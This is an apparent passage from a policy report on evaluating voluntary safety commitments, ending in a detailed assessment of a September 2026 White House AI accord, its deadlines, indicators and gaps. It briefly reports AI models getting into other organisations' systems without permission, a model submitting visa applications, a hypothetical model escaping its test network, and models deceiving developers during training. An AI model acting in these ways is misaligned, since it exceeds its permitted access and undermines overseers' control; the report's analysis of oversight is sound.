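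The commitment may still have stopped the company from cancelling a test later. An evaluator could look for occasions when someone proposed to drop or shorten a test, and find out why the company kept it. Emails and minutes from those discussions would be more useful than a final report that only lists the tests.

Staff may exaggerate the commitment's influence if they expect an evaluator to read their plans, so the most trustworthy baseline comes from records written before the company knew about the negotiations. An external auditor could read these records in confidence and publish only how many decisions had changed, much as evaluators of the Responsibility Deal classified partners' plans.

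#### Staggered starting dates

If companies join a commitment at different times, those that have not yet joined can serve as a comparison group. The EPA had an opportunity to do this with its 33/50 program, because it invited companies in several waves between 1991 and 1994. But it invited the biggest polluters first, so the waves differed from the start.

The signing dates of the 2023 White House commitments vary even less. The first two groups of companies signed only two months apart, and only Apple joined in 2024.

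A government could make a fairer comparison by drawing lots to decide when each company starts. Suppose six companies agree to a new security check, and a draw selects three to begin in January and three in July. There are 20 ways to choose the first three, so even if the check had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three early starters improved more than all three late starters by June. Any less clear-cut result would be weak evidence. The late starters might also prepare in advance, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

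Such a delay is hard to justify for an urgent safeguard. It makes more sense for a new check that officials could not introduce everywhere at once anyway, perhaps because there are too few auditors.

#### Practices the commitment names and practices it omits

Researchers can also compare practices within the same companies. If a commitment changes behaviour, the practices it names should improve faster than similar ones it leaves out.

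The EPA's figures allow this comparison for chemicals. Releases of the 17 chemicals in 33/50 fell by 15.4% between 1988 and 1990, and releases of other chemicals fell by 14.3%, so the two trends were similar before the programme. From 1990 to 1995, releases of the 33/50 chemicals fell by 46.9% and releases of the others fell by 25.3%. This comparison is much more favourable to the programme than the one between companies.

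However, the treaty on the ozone layer was forcing companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals. Without those two, the fall from 1990 to 1995 was about 40%, still well above 25.3%. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990 also gave companies a reason to cut some of the remaining chemicals. The comparison is convincing only if no other rule singled out the same chemicals.

Suppose a commitment covers the security of model weights but not of training code. An auditor checks for the same ten security controls on each. Before signing, a company has four of the ten in place for each. A year later it has eight for the weights and six for the code, so the estimated effect of the commitment is two extra controls.

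The true effect could be larger than the estimate if work on protecting the weights also made the code more secure. It could be smaller if the company moved engineers from securing the code to protecting the weights. If the weights and the code would each have gained three controls without the commitment, then the commitment gave the weights one more control and the code one fewer, and the company gained nothing overall. The auditor should therefore ask where the staff and money came from.

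Evaluators should choose the comparison practices and publish that choice before they see any results. The disagreements over 33/50 show that reasonable researchers can get different answers by choosing different companies, years or chemicals. An evaluator who makes those choices after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, favour the answer the sponsor wants.

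## Worked assessment of the September 2026 White House accord

Evaluators should choose their measures before there are any results, and outsiders can still do that for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. On 3 December they agreed on its first deadlines, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, so none had passed as of 4 December.

### What the accord contains

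The accord is one page of commitments and one page of signatures. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. "Super Intelligence" in that headline means AI in general, not a system cleverer than people. It is President Trump's preferred term, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it on the day of the signing.

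Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
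2. The company empowers an internal team to check that the controls work and that any problems get fixed.
3. The company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls work.
4. The company designates an independent committee of its board. The committee oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

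The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps" in law, and said they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them. President Trump also signed the accord, but only the companies made promises in it.

The accord covers fewer subjects than the White House commitments of 2023. None of its four layers deals with public reports, markers on AI-generated images, discrimination or the security of model weights. The accord also lacks the strongest Seoul promise, that a company will not deploy a model if it can't bring the risks below its own thresholds. But neither earlier text required a company to have outsiders check its controls, or gave its directors a role in those checks.

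The clause on hacking reflects recent events. According to Infosecurity Magazine, by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during testing. The clause is the only one in the four layers that describes how models should behave, but the word "ensure" makes it ambiguous. A single break-in breaches the accord if "ensure" is a guarantee, whereas a company can comply with reasonable controls that sometimes fail if the word only describes the purpose of the controls.

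*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that, according to a State Department spokesman, a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The accord provides no way to decide whether such an incident is a breach.

Which models the accord covers is also unclear, because none of the layers defines a frontier model. An executive order issued the same day required officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, Business Standard reported. That definition may not settle the question, because the accord applies to companies with "frontier models".

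### Who signed and who did not

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Mark Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment. Whether that is true depends on which labs count as major. Amazon and Microsoft build AI models and signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, but their leaders did not sign this accord.

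Microsoft has agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing office early versions of its models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The office's tests can find a dangerous capability before release, but they would not show whether Microsoft monitors its models properly during training, which the accord's first layer covers.

No foreign developer signed the accord, including Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A company's absence doesn't show that it refused, because the signing followed a meeting at the White House and some developers may not have been invited.

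The list does include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which had all disclosed incidents involving their own models. The accord's lack of a procedure for joining is a larger gap. If Amazon wanted to sign, it isn't clear whom it would ask or whether the existing deadlines would apply.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The original accord had no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met representatives of all six companies and agreed on deadlines. CNA quotes the main terms from the White House's statement.

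By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". It also has to announce a process for introducing controls over how its models access digital and technical systems. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

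The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by 31 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. Nvidia was not a member of the forum when researchers scored the 2023 commitments, so this channel will reach every signatory only if Nvidia has since joined or can take part another way.

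#### Changes in wording

Faisal applies the phrase "will aim" to all the deadlines, but in the passages that CNA quotes it covers only the board meeting. A company whose committee hasn't met by 31 January can therefore say that it tried, while a company without minimum standards on that date has missed a firmer promise.

The December wording also differs from the accord's in less obvious ways. In September the companies promised an outside assessment of whether their controls worked, but in December they promised an auditor to "monitor model safety". A company could meet the December version by hiring someone to test its models, even if nobody from outside checked its controls.

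The controls were meant to prevent "unintended" access to technical systems in the September version and "unexpected" access in the December version. If a developer knows that one of its models breaks out of its test network about once in every thousand runs, the next escape will be unintended but hardly unexpected. The drafters probably saw no difference between the two words. An auditor should still write "unintended" into the contract, because it covers failures the developer already knows about.

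#### Meeting every deadline without a working control

The deadlines cover preparations for the controls, but there is still no date by which the controls have to work. Faisal points out that there is no date for finishing an audit either.

Suppose a company signs a contract with an auditor on 30 December, names four people to its internal team and announces a plan to introduce new controls during 2027. Its board committee meets on 20 January, and the company adopts its minimum standards on 31 January. The company has met every deadline, but the committee reviewed compliance before the standards existed, and the auditor can't yet test the new controls, which may not start until June.

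The companies already have some controls, so an auditor would have something to examine in January. But the short timetable is another reason for caution. A company that began looking for an auditor on 3 December had four weeks to compare candidates, check for conflicts of interest and negotiate access. It may well have hired a firm it already knew.

### Turning the deadlines into indicators

The table turns each dated promise into a yes-or-no question and marks it as of 4 December 2026, using the White House's statement, news coverage of the meeting and what Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced about evaluators. "Met" means public evidence supports a yes. "Not met" would mean the deadline had passed without the company keeping its promise. "Not observable" means this evidence supports neither mark, so a company could change its mark by publishing more.

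| Indicator | Deadline | Mark on 4 December 2026 | Do the terms require public evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the company formed an internal team to check its controls? | 31 December | Not observable | No |
| Has the company engaged an outside auditor or evaluator? | 31 December | Met at Anthropic and OpenAI, not observable at the other four | No |
| Has the company announced how it will introduce its controls? | 31 December | Not observable | Yes |
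| Has the company drafted roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity? | 31 December | Not observable | Unclear |
| Does the company have written minimum standards for its controls? | 31 January | Not observable | No |
| Has an independent board committee met to review compliance? | 31 January | Not observable | No |

Of the table's 36 marks (six questions for each of six companies), two are "met", 34 are "not observable" and none is "not met". That is unsurprising one day after the meeting. The last column is more worrying, because it means most of the marks could stay the same after the deadlines pass. A company could keep or break at least four of its six promises without publishing anything.

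The two marks of "met" also depend on reading "hire" generously. Anthropic pays the consultancy Faculty, and METR has six people working inside Anthropic. OpenAI has let in four outside organisations, including METR. But METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so a literal reading of "hire" could exclude it. That would be perverse, because an unpaid evaluator has one less reason to please the company. The indicator therefore uses "engaged" instead.

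Neither mark is good evidence that the accord changed anything, because both companies had already promised earlier in September, before the accord existed, to admit outside evaluators. A new auditor at Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX would be better evidence, especially if the company's summer plans didn't include such an audit.

On 1 February the task force could send these six questions to every signatory and publish the answers side by side two weeks later. It should record a missing answer as "no evidence supplied" rather than "not met". If the task force doesn't send the questions, a congressional committee could. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, four weeks before the last deadline.

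### The accord against eight conditions

| Condition | What the text provides | What it leaves open | Public evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | No reward or penalty, only the remark that codifying the steps "may make sense" | What would trigger a law, and when | A bill with a date and a trigger, or government contracts that reward compliance |
| Signatories | Six American companies | How another company can join, and what happens if one leaves | A joining procedure, and signatures from Amazon and Microsoft |
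| Terms | Four layers of controls and audits, with some deadlines since December | What counts as a frontier model, a "robust" control or a solved problem | Each company's minimum standards |
| Sponsors | Signatures from the president and six company leaders | Which official and which executive answer for each promise | A list of names, with budgets and staff |
| Internal resistance | An "empowered" team, and directors who make sure that the company fixes problems | Whether either can delay a release, and whether staff can go straight to the directors | A written power to delay, and a record of when the company used it |
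| Monitoring | Reports to the board committee | Whether outsiders see the reports, and who compares the companies | A report from each company, using the same indicators on the same dates |
| Auditor independence | The word "independent" | Who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor sees and what it can publish | The main terms of each contract, and the auditor's other business with the company |
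| Consequences | A duty to fix the problems that the checks find | What happens if a company does not fix them, or misses a deadline | The official response to the first missed deadline |

The accord is strongest on sponsors. People with authority over whole companies signed it, and a task force that reports to the president obtained deadlines about nine weeks later. The board committees could also keep the work going if the original signatories leave, though their directors may have little time for it. For example, the White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI, and SpaceX's board also oversees a rocket business.

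#### Incentives outside the text

The accord gives companies no reason to comply, but recent lawsuits give them a reason to keep their models out of other people's systems. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plaintiffs argue that the company can't use its agents' autonomy as an excuse. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that autonomous systems could do more harm when they go wrong.

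These risks support the accord's first layer better than its third. A developer that fears a lawsuit wants controls that work, but it may not want an outsider's written record of each failure. It might hire a competent auditor but keep the audit's scope narrow. A lower penalty for faults that a company's own auditor finds would help counter this.

#### Power inside the companies

The accord requires the internal team to be "empowered", a word the companies also used in 2023 about their trust and safety teams. Only two of the 16 signatories later earned a point for that promise. The accord is somewhat more specific, since the new team has a defined job and the directors receive its reports.

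The accord would still have done little to help the OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Under the accord, the board committee hears from the teams that run the controls and from the auditors, but other employees have no right to approach it. If the executives who receive a warning also decide what goes into the reports, the directors may never learn of it. A company could solve this without changing the accord by giving every employee a way to write to the committee's chair.

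#### What might follow a missed deadline

Officials have already shown that they will respond to a dramatic event. Gold reported that the incident with the visa applications prompted the task force's first "action". A missed deadline is much easier to overlook. If a company has not hired an auditor by 31 December, nobody outside it may notice, and officials who praised the accord have some reason not to draw attention to the missed deadline.

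The task force could reduce that temptation by deciding in December to name any company that misses the deadline without a good reason. This would not require a new law.

### The case for the accord

#### A first step

Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies would go further and that "this is a start". The December deadlines and the accord's remark about laws and regulations fit that description. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement.

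However, the text sets no date for considering a law as a second step and doesn't name the evidence that would justify one. The White House also called its 2023 commitments a first step, and Congress had still not passed the legislation that was meant to follow. President Trump opposes a federal law. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said events had overtaken the proposals in an earlier House report on AI and called consensus "elusive".

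The accord has no deadlines after 31 January. If the companies and the task force agree dates for finishing the first audits, the accord will look much more like a first step. If they have agreed nothing more by the summer of 2027, it will be hard to defend the claim that the accord is a first step.

#### A moral obligation

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies' wording partly supports him, because they wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is firmer than a promise to try.

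A moral obligation can influence a company that cares what customers, employees and competitors think of it, but only if those people can tell whether the company has kept its word. The accord sends nearly all the evidence to the company's own directors, which removes much of the outside pressure to comply. The carmakers' promise on automatic braking was no more enforceable, but each company submitted its figures to a public file every year.

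Trump also argued that the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. This is a fair point about the shortage of qualified people, but a weak argument for self-policing under this accord, because the third layer depends on outsiders who can examine a company's controls.

He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who use AI to do harm. Duball noted that this list left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against a company that misleads the public about its safety work. Five days later, he chose the commission's chairman as one of the heads of the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The accord gives the commission no role.

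#### Cooperation instead of regulation

Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees the accord as a change of direction from the June order, which set up a voluntary programme for the government to examine models before release (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

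The two schemes could work well together, because government testers would examine a model near the end of its development while the accord's auditors examined the company's controls throughout. But the accord doesn't connect them, so an auditor who finds in March that a company's monitoring is broken has no duty to tell the officials who will test its next model in April.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that the developers were "moving together as one". If they are, each has less reason to fear that it will lose business to a competitor by being cautious. But a company can't be confident of this unless it knows whether the others are complying, and the accord doesn't provide for them to exchange audit results. The Frontier Model Forum could tell all six companies which promises each company's auditor had confirmed.

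### The case against the accord

#### No penalty

Critics are right that the accord contains no penalty. Duball found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements. California could still fine a large developer that copied an accord promise about catastrophic risk into its safety framework and then broke that promise.

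Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord leaves that race as it was, because none of its terms makes a company wait for a test result or protects a cautious company from a faster one. Even Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said after the meeting that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion".

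Pascal's "only" is probably too strong, since all 20 carmakers met their braking target under a voluntary promise with no fines. But fitting brakes didn't require them to hold back a product while a rival sold one, so their success is weak evidence about the most expensive AI promises.

#### No duty to publish

This objection is nearly right. The September text requires no public report from the internal team, the auditor or the board committee. The December terms added one exception, the announcement of how each company will introduce its controls.

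The secrecy conflicts with the accord's stated purpose, which, in Yeni Şafak's paraphrase, is to give companies, customers and the public greater confidence that AI systems operate safely. A customer who knows only that an auditor exists has little new reason for confidence. Companies could protect sensitive details and still publish the auditor's name, the controls it examined, the number of serious problems it found and how many remain unresolved.

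#### No standard for auditors

Two people who run or work in audit businesses made this objection in November. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

Two companies could both say they have an outside auditor under very different arrangements. One might pay the firm that designed its login system to spend two weeks checking who can log in to a single model. Another might give an unrelated evaluator six months, access to every model and the right to publish. The word "independent" ought to rule out the first arrangement, but the accord gives nobody the authority to reject it.

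Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds the commercial argument that a credible market protects careful auditors from rivals who would undercut them. Gujarat's pollution auditors faced the same pressure when plants chose and paid them. Both writers describe the gap accurately, though they stand to gain because stricter standards would bring more work to established firms like theirs.

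Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and an independent review of auditors' work. She accepts that the requirements need to be affordable for smaller developers. As a sign of progress, she cites a new service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC that certifies AI agents. It combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of the agents. Such a service could suit ordinary business software, but it wouldn't necessarily show a board whether a model in training was deceiving its developer.

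The signatories can settle these questions at the regular meetings on standards they promised to hold. But they set a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors and no deadline for auditor standards, so they will probably sign the contracts before they agree on the standards. Each company could limit its first contract to one year and renew it only on whatever common terms the six have agreed by then.
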